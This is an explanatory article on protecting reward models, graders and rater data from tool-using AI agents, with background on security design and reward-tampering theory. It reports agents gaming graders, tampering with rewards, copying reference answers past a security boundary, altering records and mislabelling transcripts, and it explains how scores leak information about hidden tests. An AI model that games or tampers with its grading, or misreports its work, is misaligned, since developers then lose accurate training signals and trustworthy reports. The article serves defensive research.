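# The security of reward and grading systems against AI agents that use tools

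## What grading infrastructure is and why it needs protecting

Companies that build large language models score the models' work to train them and to find out what they can do. A *grader* is any program or model that turns a piece of work into a score. It can be a few lines of code that compare an answer with a reference answer, a suite of software tests, a second language model acting as judge, or a *reward model*, which is a neural network trained to predict which outputs human or AI raters prefer. *Grading infrastructure* means the graders and everything they depend on, including answer keys, settings, logs, the *rater interfaces* through which people view outputs and record judgements, and the machines and services that support them.

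An *agent* is a language model that acts in steps through tools such as a shell, a web browser or a code editor. Agents run programs, change files and in some set-ups connect to a network, so they may have access to parts of the grading infrastructure. They can sometimes open the grader's files, for example, which a model that only returns text cannot do. Keeping agents away from those parts is mostly ordinary computer security, except that engineers must guard against the product they are building.

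### The path of a score

*Reinforcement learning* (RL) is training that makes behaviour that scores well more likely. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the clearest public accounts of how a coding task moves through RL training. The paper describes an Amazon service, also called Sandman, that supplies *sandboxes*, environments that limit what code can reach on its host machine and on the network. The service created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training jobs in two weeks.

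A task consists of an issue (a written report of a bug or a missing feature), the project's code at a fixed point in its history, a disk image with the software the project needs, and tests. A worker process sends the issue to the model as a prompt. The model responds with a command or an edit, which the worker runs in a sandbox before returning the output to the model. This repeats over many turns. A *run* is one attempt, from first prompt to final score. The *transcript* is the record of the run's tool calls and outputs, sometimes with the model's reasoning.

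The path has already crossed a *trust boundary*, a point where data or commands pass between parts that engineers trust to different degrees. Yan and colleagues trust the trainer, the graders and the cluster's control software, but not the code the model writes. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a boundary in much the same place. Training code runs on trusted GPU servers, model-written code runs in sandboxes, and the network allows traffic between the two only through a single gateway.

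Another boundary is the sandbox's outer edge. Coding work often needs software packages, and some operators let sandboxes fetch them from an internal package store. This store is a *shared service*, meaning that many sandboxes use it at once, so one weakness in it can affect them all.

When the agent stops, Amazon's trainer extracts a patch (the list of changes to the code) and applies it in a separate grading sandbox. The patch is untrusted input to a trusted process, so the trainer restores the official tests before grading. It also drops any changes to test-configuration files, because an earlier agent had used such a file to bypass the tests.

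After the agent finishes, its code runs again, this time next to the tests that judge it. This boundary is easy to miss because the agent is no longer running. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long coding projects, the grader runs agent-written code under an account that cannot write to the reward file or read the expected outputs. In *sudo L7* (2026), another coding benchmark, the marking scheme enters the container only after the agent's turn ends, and the grade comes from the grader's own output, never from a file the agent could have changed.

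The verdict finally crosses to the learner, the program that adjusts the model's weights. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, a training framework from Huawei, set out a common version of the arithmetic. The model attempts the same task $G$ times, and the grader gives each run $i$ a reward $r_i$ of 0 or 1. Each run then receives an *advantage*:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G) + \delta}$$

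Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in that run, and a negative one makes it less likely. If every run scores the same, all advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The formula does not depend on how a run earned its reward of 1, which is why Du and colleagues call the learning signal "only as trustworthy as the sandbox and the verifier".

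Tasks without tests need other graders. OpenAI's *Graders*, a documentation page for outside developers, lists exact text checks, measures of text similarity, model judges and custom Python code. Developers can combine these graders with a formula. (OpenAI is retiring the product.) The Python grader receives both the model's output and the reference answer, and runs without network access. A model judge receives the untrusted output directly in its prompt, alongside the trusted grading instructions.

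### What there is to protect

Security engineers sort harms to information into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Data Integrity* (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, defines confidentiality as keeping to authorized limits on access and disclosure, integrity as guarding against improper change or destruction, and availability as timely and reliable access. The US federal standard *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* equates a loss of confidentiality with unauthorized disclosure, which for a grader may mean disclosure to the agent whose work it grades.

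| Asset | If secrecy fails | If integrity fails | If availability fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader code and tests | Agents can fit their work to the checks and skip the rest of the task | Bad work passes | Runs end with no score, or with a false zero |
| Answer keys | Agents can copy the answer | Correct work fails, and work that matches the altered key passes | Developers cannot grade the tasks that need them |
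| Reward model weights | Anyone holding a copy can search it for outputs that it overrates | Every later score shifts, perhaps with no visible error | Training that depends on the model stops |
| Settings, such as time limits and network rules | Agents learn where the limits and gaps are | The same work earns a different score | Jobs stall or start under the wrong conditions |
| Rater judgements | Raters lose privacy, and a model could learn to suit particular raters | The reward model learns preferences that nobody holds | Developers cannot correct the reward model |
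| Transcripts and audit logs (records for later checking) | Old answers and passwords leak into new runs | Reviewers cannot tell how a score came about | Investigators have nothing to examine |
| Credentials | An agent can act as a trusted part of the system | Forged or widened permissions open the other assets | Graders lose access to systems they need |

The columns overlap in practice. Huang and colleagues warn that when a package mirror or a gateway goes down, agents fail tasks they might have solved, which corrupts the reward. Yan and colleagues graded 500 reference patches, the known solutions to a set of coding tasks, under several conditions. Fifteen got different verdicts depending on the conditions, eleven of them when the sandbox blocked outbound traffic. Security measures can therefore change scores, so engineers have to recheck the tests after tightening a sandbox.

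Amazon's engineers also found an integrity gap in earlier versions of Sandman, which blocked outbound traffic from some sandboxes but did not authenticate incoming commands. In a live check, an unrelated program on the cluster ran commands inside the sandboxes. With the same access to a grading sandbox, a program could have changed its files and the reward. Sandman now requires a separate token for each sandbox. Yan and colleagues report no misuse, but they had no request logs to check for past use of this access.

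As for secrecy, DeepSeek's agents searched the platform's own log files for leftover answers. Huang and colleagues responded with access controls on those files.

### Gaming and tampering

Researchers use *reward hacking* to mean any way an agent gets a high score other than the intended one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides it into *reward gaming*, in which the agent exploits a flaw in what the grader rewards but leaves the grader intact, and *reward tampering*, in which the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward.

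If a grader gives higher marks to code made of simple functions, an agent can game it by splitting its program into absurdly small functions, which raises the score without improving the code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, gives this example. If the grader runs its tests and stores the result in a file, an agent tampers with the grade if its code changes a stored "fail" to "pass", because the score then no longer comes from the tests. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) covers tampering with the program that computes the reward, with its output, and with the feedback that developers use to update it.

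Reward gaming and reward tampering need different fixes. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* treats gaming as solvable in principle by a better reward model, but leaves open whether that works in practice. A better reward model does not help if the agent can overwrite the model's output, which engineers need access control to prevent.

Stolen answers are hard to classify under the definitions above. OpenAI's technical report on an incident of July 2026 describes an agent in training whose task was to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to write into the environment that held the original, gained access to it and copied the reference answer into its submission. The stolen asset was a reference solution, and the boundary that failed was the one between the agent's workspace and the reference environment. This counts as gaming because the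 grader worked as designed and correctly reported a match, even though the agent breached a security boundary. Whether a grader is intact is therefore a separate question from whether an agent has breached security.

Gaming is even harder to distinguish from tampering when the feedback comes from humans. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) studies models that manipulate users into giving good ratings. If the user is the grader, manipulating the user might count as altering the grader. The paper calls this "feedback gaming" and keeps "tampering" for deeper and more lasting effects, such as a change in what the user wants, but it acknowledges that either description fits the mathematics.

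### Why a false score costs more in training

A false score in a test misrepresents the model but doesn't change it. This can still do harm, because developers use test results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release, but they can fix the grader and rerun the test. In training, a false score changes the model's weights. OpenAI's library-copying agent received a positive reward, and training then reinforced the copying.

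The formula for advantages makes the effect worse on broken tasks, because it gives rarer passes larger advantages and any pass on an impossible task is false. If a model attempts an impossible task eight times and fails honestly each time, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. If one of the eight runs obtains a false pass, its advantage is about 2.6, compared with 1 for an honest pass on a task that half the runs solve.

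Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contains the most direct evidence of what training on bad scores does to a model. The company trained a large model on 80 real training environments that earlier models had hacked or that reviewers had found hackable. It then tested the model in simulated scenarios, where another model invented the results of every tool call. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and was willing to tamper with its own reward function. The same model before this training did not behave as badly, nor did several of Anthropic's public models. This was an extreme test, because every training environment was hackable. By comparison, when Anthropic froze its production environments for about a month in spring 2026, it flagged just over 10% of them, some only for broken tasks or wrong settings. The experiment is good evidence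 that bad scores can teach a general willingness to cheat, but much weaker evidence about how far this happens in ordinary training.

Undoing the damage from reward hacking means going back to older weights. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. It then changed the environments and resumed training from a checkpoint that predated the behaviour.

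### Why engineers treat the agent as untrusted

A grader can be compromised without the outside attacker or disloyal employee that traditional security guards against. RL strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, so if an agent happens to find a route to the grader during a run, training will favour that route. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July 2026, they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their grader worked.

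Agents can also cause damage by mistake. Huang and colleagues report that an agent's routine file search crashed the operating system it was running on. Agents also produce much of the evidence about their own behaviour, and case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog include agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. For this reason, Ghosh (2026), in *Signed RL Environments*, objects to graders that read transcripts. Such graders fail Ghosh's standard of *reward integrity*, which requires that the reward depend only on what the agent did and that the grader check every requirement against evidence the agent cannot write.

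An agent can be untrusted without being hostile. Ghosh had Claude models replace a leaked password in a mock cloud and told them not to open other services' secrets. They opened one in 11 of 24 runs, each time while searching the whole project for the leaked password. When the instructions repeated the rule at that step, the count fell to 0 of 24. Across 127 further runs on eight hardened tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 never took a shortcut that a grader would have rewarded. These results suggest that many violations come from carelessness, which clearer instructions can fix. They do not justify giving an agent write access to its own score, because a grader has to stay secure over millions of runs and against models not yet tested.

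### Training, evaluation and deployment

The same agent can encounter grading infrastructure in three settings. Two of them are training, where scores change the model's weights, and evaluation, which Huang and colleagues describe as following a similar path except that the result only measures the model. Training and evaluation often share machines. OpenAI, for example, used one container service for both, with network rules that varied by workload. Evaluations can also be less guarded. In hacking tests, OpenAI and Anthropic switch off safeguards that are present in the models their customers use, so that they can measure full ability.

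*Deployment*, meaning real use outside the lab, can feed back into training. Cursor, which makes a code editor, converts users' responses to its Composer model into rewards and can ship a new version about every five hours. Jackson and colleagues write that the model can learn to exploit any point where parts of that pipeline connect. At first the pipeline threw away examples with invalid tool calls, and Composer learned to emit a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. Cursor now counts such calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues also see an advantage in training on real use, because users complain when a hack leaves them with bad work, a signal that simulated tests lack.

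Agents deployed inside a lab may be assigned to work on the grading infrastructure, and a sandbox does little to protect that infrastructure from an agent that maintains it. DeepSeek's agents build training environments on the same platform that later trains other agents. The company gives builders separate accounts and strips leftover data from each environment so that reference answers are not passed along with it. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that its internal use of autonomous agents had reached a scale that traditional access and monitoring methods "weren't built for".

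### What the public record leaves out

Labs publish partial descriptions of these systems, and much of the detail comes out after something has gone wrong. In a report on an incident, OpenAI described its research containers, their package store and the credential that many of the containers shared. Anthropic published its account of environment reviews a month after disclosing that its models had broken into real computer systems. The Amazon and DeepSeek papers were not prompted by an incident, but they describe sandbox services and contain little information about where a lab keeps reward model weights or raters' judgements.

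Outside checks have been short. The METR investigation had three people on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. METR said the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise. There were too many transcripts for the investigators to read themselves, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Their remit did not include confirming OpenAI's own report, so OpenAI is the only source for most details of how it built its research environment.

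## Protecting the reward signal in theory, 1972 to 2019

Security engineers and AI theorists worked on this problem separately, long before language models could run code. From the early 1970s, engineers studied how to run untrusted programs on machines that hold secrets. Theorists later asked what a reward-maximising agent would do if it could access the system that computes its reward. The engineers' methods mostly remove the opportunity to tamper, while some theorists tried to design agents that would have no incentive to do so.

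### A monitor for every access

The US Air Force commissioned James Anderson, a civilian contractor, to develop security standards for computers on which many people handled classified and unclassified data at once (Digital Guardian, *A Tribute to a Change Agent*). In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), Anderson assumed that some users would be malicious and would look for flaws that gave them control of the machine. To counter them, he proposed the *reference monitor*, a component that checks each attempt by a user or program to read or change something against a set of access rules.

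A reference monitor must check every access, be impossible for the programs it controls to alter, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Amazon's early Sandman sandboxes failed the first requirement because they accepted commands without checking who had sent them. A grader fails the second if the code under test can edit the grader.

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight broader design principles. Nobody at the time had a complete method for building a large system without security flaws. They argued that this was partly because engineers have to prevent every unauthorised action, including those they haven't thought of. The right-hand column below applies each principle to grading.

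| Principle | What it asks | Example in a grading system |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the protection small and simple | One short program writes all scores |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless a rule allows it | A sandbox starts with no network access |
| Complete mediation | Check every access | Every command to a sandbox needs a valid token |
| Open design | Don't depend on attackers' ignorance of the design | The grader stays secure after an agent reads its code |
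| Separation of privilege | Require two keys where possible | Two people approve any change to an answer key |
| Least privilege | Give each part only the access its job needs | The test runner cannot read other tasks' answers |
| Least common mechanism | Share as little as possible between users | Runs do not share a cache they can write to |
| Psychological acceptability | Make the protection easy to use correctly | Engineers can debug a grader without borrowing a powerful password |

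Saltzer and Schroeder also discussed two ideas from physical security that they thought applied less well to computers. One was to compare the effort needed to break a protection with the attacker's resources. That comparison seems to favor agents over graders, since RL gives agents the same tasks repeatedly and they lose little when an attempt fails. The other was to record break-ins instead of preventing them all, which does not work if the intruder can erase the record.

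### Information that leaks through permitted channels

Access rules control what a program can read, but not what it does with the information afterwards. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to stop a program from passing on what it learns. He imagined a customer who gives confidential data to a service that someone else owns. The customer can detect bad work from the wrong outputs, but Lampson warned that a leak will usually leave no sign.

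A program can leak data through storage, such as a file that another program reads later. It can also leak through its legitimate outputs. Lampson's example is the bill for the service, whose amount could encode some of the customer's data. Finally, a program can leak through *covert channels*, which nobody designed to carry information. For instance, it can vary how heavily it uses the machine while another program measures the load.

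Forbidding the confined program to call any other program would close many of these channels, but Lampson considered this impractical. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* instead gives two rules. The caller must be able to control everything the program sends through its legitimate and covert channels, and the operating system must enforce the caller's choices, for example by slowing the program down to hide its timing. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

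A grader's score is a legitimate channel for information that engineers cannot close, because a score that carried no information would be useless for training. If an agent sees only "pass" or "fail", each submission reveals at most one bit about the hidden tests through the score, so a thousand submissions could reveal up to a thousand bits. Engineers who hide the tests therefore also have to consider how often an agent can request a score.

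### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

OpenSSH is a program for logging in to remote computers. Its server needs full control of the machine to check passwords and open sessions for any user. It also has to process data from people who haven't logged in yet. When one process did both jobs, a single bug in the code that read network data could give an attacker full control of the machine.

Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, describe how they split the server in two. Login then works as follows:

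1. The server starts a privileged process, called the monitor, and an unprivileged worker. OpenSSH confines the worker to an empty directory and runs it under an account with no other use.
2. The worker handles all the network data, which is where most of the complicated and exposed code sits.
3. When the worker needs something that requires privilege, such as a password check, it sends the monitor a request from a short list.
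4. The monitor decides whether the login has succeeded. The worker cannot declare success itself.
5. After a successful login, a new process takes over with only that user's rights.

An attacker who takes over the worker gains an account with almost no access and can send the monitor only a few kinds of request. Ideally, according to *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, an error just denies service to the attacker.

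Provos and colleagues report that the split prevents known vulnerabilities in earlier versions of OpenSSH, including some discovered only after they built it. This is good evidence for the design, since they could not have tailored it to the later bugs. OpenSSH later made privilege separation mandatory. In *Separating OpenSSH's Privileges For Safety*, Provos hoped that it would end privilege escalation altogether, but a bug in the monitor, or in the operating system that keeps the two processes apart, can still give an attacker full control.

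The same design suits a grader that runs tests, and *Multi-step SWE* applies part of it by running agents' code under a restricted account. But OpenSSH's monitor checks whether a password matches, which has a definite answer, whereas a grader may have to decide whether a large program works or an essay is any good. The part that decides may be a neural network that reads the agent's text directly. Engineers can make the program that stores the score small, but often not the part that judges the work, so an agent can earn a false pass without breaking into anything.

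### Agents that can reach their own reward

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats stimulate themselves by pressing a lever. The rats kept pressing and neglected food and sleep. AI researchers borrowed the word *wireheading* from such experiments to describe an agent taking control of its reward signal instead of doing the task the signal is meant to reward.

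Researchers disagreed about whether advanced agents would wirehead. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents have reasons to preserve their goals, because an agent that uses its present goals to judge a change to them will usually see the change as a loss. Roman Yampolskiy was less optimistic in a 2014 paper on the security of *utility functions*, which agents use to rank outcomes. According to *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018), he compared wireheading to human addiction and concluded that it was a real and open problem for rational agents that improve themselves. Much of the disagreement depends on whether an agent pursues the reward signal or the outcomes that its reward function scores highly.

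*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, took a more practical approach. RL textbooks treat reward as coming from the environment, but in practice a sensor or a computer has to produce it, and an agent with enough access could change that device. Amodei and colleagues suggested isolating the agent from its reward signal in a sandbox, along with testing and *formal verification* (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification), but added that "we cannot expect this to catch every possible bug".

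They also proposed *trip wires*, which are deliberate weaknesses that developers monitor and that a well-behaved agent would leave alone. A trip wire can reveal an agent that tampers, though a capable agent might recognise it and cheat elsewhere. Another proposal was to lock the reward function before the agent starts work. That protects the function from the agent, but it also prevents developers from correcting the function when the agent finds a flaw. A third was to have the agent predict the results of its plans, so that any plan to replace the reward function could be penalised before the agent carried it out.

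### Learning from rewards that may be false

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied whether an agent could do well despite false rewards. They separate the true reward $\dot{R}(s)$ of a state $s$ from the reward $\hat{R}(s)$ that the agent observes:

$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s\big(\dot{R}(s)\big)$$

The function $C_s$ describes how the reward signal is corrupted in state $s$. Where the signal is accurate, $C_s$ leaves the reward unchanged. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading, so $C_s$ turns every true reward there into 1.

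They measure failure by *regret*, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than the best agent that knows which world it is in. Their first theorem shows that if every pattern of corruption is possible, no agent can cut its worst-case regret below half the maximum. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image in which every true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption reverses the change, so the agent observes the same rewards in both. In the same way, the robot cannot tell whether the shower or the kitchen is giving it false readings. The agent therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and a high true reward in one means a low true reward in the other.

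Limiting the corruption does not help much by itself. The paper constructs cases with at most two corrupt states in which an ordinary RL agent has an average regret of $1 - 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, the regret is 0.99, where 1 is the worst possible. An agent that treats its reward only as evidence about the true reward does just as badly, because it cannot find out which states are corrupt.

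Better data can solve the problem. In ordinary RL, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so if the state is corrupt, the agent has no other information to check the reward against. Everitt and colleagues let the agent learn about a state from other states, as when the robot asks someone in the kitchen whether showering is useful. If at most $q$ states give false information, the agent can learn the true reward of any state that it can observe from a safe state or from more than $2q$ states. With $q=1$, observations from three states are enough, because at least two will be correct and the agent can use the majority value.

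This assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is when it gets the information. An agent that altered a central database of scores could falsify all three observations at once. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues later addressed agents that can influence every feedback channel. Their method collects approval for one action while the agent takes another, independently chosen one.

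The 2017 paper's other remedy is *quantilisation*, in which the agent picks at random among many high-reward states instead of going to the one with the highest reward. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, average regret stays below about 0.06, provided that states with high true reward are common and the agent can stay in any state it chooses. In hard coding tasks, states with high true reward may be too rare, because ways to fool the tests can outnumber honest solutions. A random choice among high-scoring states would then mostly select cheats.

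### Judging plans by the present reward function

Everitt and Hutter took up the question of motive in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They let the reward function change during a run and treat its settings, $\Theta_k$ at time $k$, as part of the world. The rest of the world at that time is $S_k$. A standard RL agent at time $t$ chooses the plan with the highest expected value of

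$$\sum_{k=t}^{m} R(S_k;\Theta_k)$$

where $m$ is the last step. This is the reward that the system will later record, under whatever settings are in force by then. Everitt and Hutter's alternative, *current reward function optimisation*, instead maximises

$$\sum_{k=t}^{m} R(S_k;\Theta_t)$$

Changing this one subscript makes the agent judge every future state by the settings in force when it chooses. Everitt and Hutter credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who designed agents that could rewrite any part of their own code.

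Their running example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds there and no rocks, so each diamond earns $+1$ per step and each rock $-1$. Two squares on the floor hold these settings, and stepping on a square flips its sign. Suppose the grid has one diamond and three rocks. Once the objects are in place, the reward per step is:

| Plan | Reward later recorded | Reward by the present function |
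|---|---|---|
| Bring only the diamond | $1$ | $1$ |
| Bring everything and leave the settings alone | $1-3=-2$ | $1-3=-2$ |
| Flip the rock setting, then bring everything | $1+3=4$ | $1-3=-2$ |

If there is enough time to carry out each plan, the standard agent flips the setting and gets a recorded reward of 4. The alternative agent can predict that flipping it would give the same recorded reward, but it values that result at $-2$ and fetches the diamond.

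Everitt and Hutter explain the difference with *causal influence diagrams*, graphs whose arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to tamper with the settings if a path runs from one of its actions, through the settings, to the reward it is maximising. The standard agent has such a path because its current action affects the settings that determine its later rewards. The alternative agent uses the settings from before the action, so the action cannot affect them.

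In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tried both designs in a similar grid. The standard agent quickly learned to tamper and collected more reward, while the other agent did not tamper and was much better at collecting diamonds. The experiment confirms that the mechanism works in a toy world where the designers knew exactly which objects held the reward settings.

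The alternative agent also needs a rule for planning around its future self, which will follow whatever settings are in force at that time. If it takes this into account, it has a reason to protect its present settings, as Omohundro predicted. That helps against intruders, but it also gives the agent a reason to stop its developers from correcting a mistake. If it instead plans as though its future self will keep the present settings, it has no reason to resist correction or to protect the settings, and it will walk over a switch that lies on the shortest route.

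### Tampering with feedback and observations

An agent that learns its reward function from people can tamper with their feedback. Everitt and Hutter's appendix gives an example in which the agent takes two actions. The user wants diamonds, and an honest expert has already told the agent so. Each attempt to fetch a diamond succeeds 25% of the time, so two attempts have an expected reward of $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$. The agent could instead use its first action to consult a fool, who always answers "rock", and its second to fetch a rock, which never fails. Because the reward model relies on the latest feedback, this plan earns a guaranteed reward of 1, so a standard agent chooses it.

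An agent that uses its present reward function and ignores later changes to it gives the fool plan a value of 0 and looks for diamonds. An agent that takes its future self into account behaves worse here. In a version where the expert and the fool chase this second agent to give it feedback, it starts by running from both, because either could change its reward function.

Everitt and Hutter discuss two further remedies. The first treats feedback as evidence about what the user wants. An agent that knows the fool always gives the same answer has no reason to ask, because it would learn nothing. This requires developers to specify how likely each piece of feedback is in every situation, including after the agent has tampered with the feedback. The agent cannot learn those probabilities from data, because it never observes the user's true wishes. The second remedy scores a plan using the feedback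 the user would have given if the agent had followed a known safe policy. If that policy never visits the fool, the fool's answer has no effect, but the agent must accurately predict what would have happened under the safe policy.

An agent may also falsify the reward function's input, for example by gluing a picture of a finished task in front of a camera. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* lists this as a point of attack, along with the hardware register that holds the reward. Everitt and Hutter would apply the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the camera image. If those beliefs are accurate, a picture of diamonds doesn't count as diamonds. Their proposal conflicts with the security engineers' approach, in which graders rely on evidence that the agent cannot write.

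### Opportunity and motive

Everitt and Hutter preferred to change the objective because they expected isolation to fail eventually, writing that "a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most defenses". Lampson also doubted that every channel could be found, which supports their view. Isolation also depends on the operating system and every shared service beneath it, and it does nothing to prevent reward gaming. Its large practical advantage is that engineers can test a boundary by attacking it, without knowing what the agent is trying to achieve. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) still calls for architectures in which agents cannot control their reward signals.

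A changed objective would keep working after an agent got past the boundary, but it depends on more assumptions. The agent must be able to consult the real reward function about states it has not visited. A learned prediction of the reward signal is not a safe substitute, because an agent that tampers once by accident may learn to predict high reward for tampering again. The settings must also affect only the reward. If a passing grade unlocked a tool that the agent needed for its task, even an agent optimizing its present reward function would have a reason to forge the grade.

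The proposal also describes an idealised planner whose objective the designers choose. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter thought that planning agents would be fairly easy to convert, and that agents which learn directly from rewards, without a model of the world, might be harder. Common RL methods for language models learn directly from rewards in this way, and they reinforce successful tampering like any other success. Developers also can't read a trained network's objective from its weights to check whether the conversion worked.

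Even a perfect implementation of Everitt and Hutter's design would leave an agent with some motives to cheat. OpenAI's library-copying agent stole a reference solution without tampering with the grader. An agent built to their design would have had the same reason to do so, because a copied answer still counts as correct under the present reward function. Removing the advantage would have required either blocking access to the reference solution or penalising copying in the reward function.

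## Human raters, reward models and user feedback, 2017 to 2026

Nobody knows how to write a reward formula for a good summary or a helpful answer, the way Everitt and Hutter could for a grid of rocks and diamonds. AI labs instead collected people's judgements and trained reward models to predict them. Their grading systems then depended on contractors, the web pages those contractors used and, eventually, the customers of finished products.

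### Comparing video clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and players of Atari video games without showing them the true score. Three processes ran side by side:

1. The agent acted, and an RL algorithm adjusted it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicted.
2. A program picked pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and sent them to a person, who chose the better clip, called a tie or marked the pair as impossible to compare. A database stored the choices and ties.
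3. A training program fitted the reward model to the stored judgements and passed the new version to the first process.

Contractors took three to five seconds on average to judge a pair of clips. The robots needed about 700 judgements per task and the Atari agents 5,500. A day of Atari training on a rented cloud machine with one graphics processor cost about 25 dollars, less than the 36 dollars that Christiano and colleagues estimated for five hours of judging at the US minimum wage. The agents could only press game buttons or move joints, so they could not reach the database of judgements.

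Agents could still exploit the reward model's mistakes. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the judgements at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. One agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. Collecting fresh judgements during training helped prevent this. The result is evidence against locking the reward function before the agent starts work, at least when the function is learned.

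Fresh human judgements do not help if the evaluator misunderstands what a clip shows. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The agent earned the evaluators' approval by exploiting their single camera view, which gave them little sense of depth. It had not accessed any records or software. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

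This was reward gaming, because the database correctly recorded what people believed they saw. The case also shows that an agent can mislead a rater without any idea that raters exist. RL reinforced the hand positions people approved of, and some were misleading.

### How InstructGPT turned rankings into rewards

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same approach to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples. Models then wrote several answers to each of about 33,000 further prompts, and the contractors judged them.

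The contractors worked in a web page, where they scored each answer from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for problems such as harmful advice or a failure to follow the instruction. On a second screen they ranked four to nine answers from best to worst. Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried earlier models on OpenAI's website, where OpenAI notified them that it could use their data for training. The rater interface therefore contained customers' text as well as the model's, although OpenAI filtered the training prompts for personal information.

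A ranking of $K$ answers yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which is 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. For a prompt $x$, let $y_w$ be the answer that the contractor preferred and $y_l$ the other one. The reward model gives each a score $r_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and its loss on the pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

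The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the scores into the probability that a contractor prefers the first answer. Training averages the loss over all pairs and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that a contractor will choose A with probability 0.73. If the contractor chooses A, the loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$, and training widens the gap a little. If the contractor chooses B, the loss is $-\log 0.27 \approx 1.31$, and training narrows the gap. Choosing B has a larger effect on the scores because the slope of the loss is 0.73 instead of 0.27.

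If someone reversed a judgement in the database that the reward model had predicted correctly, the false record would have about 2.7 times as much influence on the model as the true one had. Reviewers would also struggle to spot the change, because OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and an altered record would look like an ordinary disagreement.

Once OpenAI had trained the reward model, it no longer needed a person to judge each answer. In the RL stage, the language model received a prompt and wrote one answer, the reward model scored it, and the episode ended. The reward also included a penalty:

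$$R(x,y)=r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the probability under the earlier model trained to imitate contractors, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. An answer loses reward if RL has made it much more likely. This discourages the model from drifting towards strange answers that the reward model overrates. In a test on held-out contractors, reward models predicted 69.6% of choices correctly, so they made many errors that RL could exploit.

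### Where the reward model runs

OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for the largest InstructGPT model, which had 175 billion. The smaller model saved computing power, and OpenAI had found larger reward models unstable to train. The InstructGPT paper gives the reward model's size and training method but does not identify the machines that ran it or who could open its files.

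The method limits how far engineers can isolate the weights. An RL job must call the reward model to score every answer. Engineers could keep the weights out of the job by putting the model behind a service that accepts an answer and returns a score. But Ouyang and colleagues also used the reward model as the starting point for the *value function*, a second network that estimates how much reward to expect. That requires a copy of the weights inside the job, where anyone who could read the job's files could take it.

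### What a text-only model could reach

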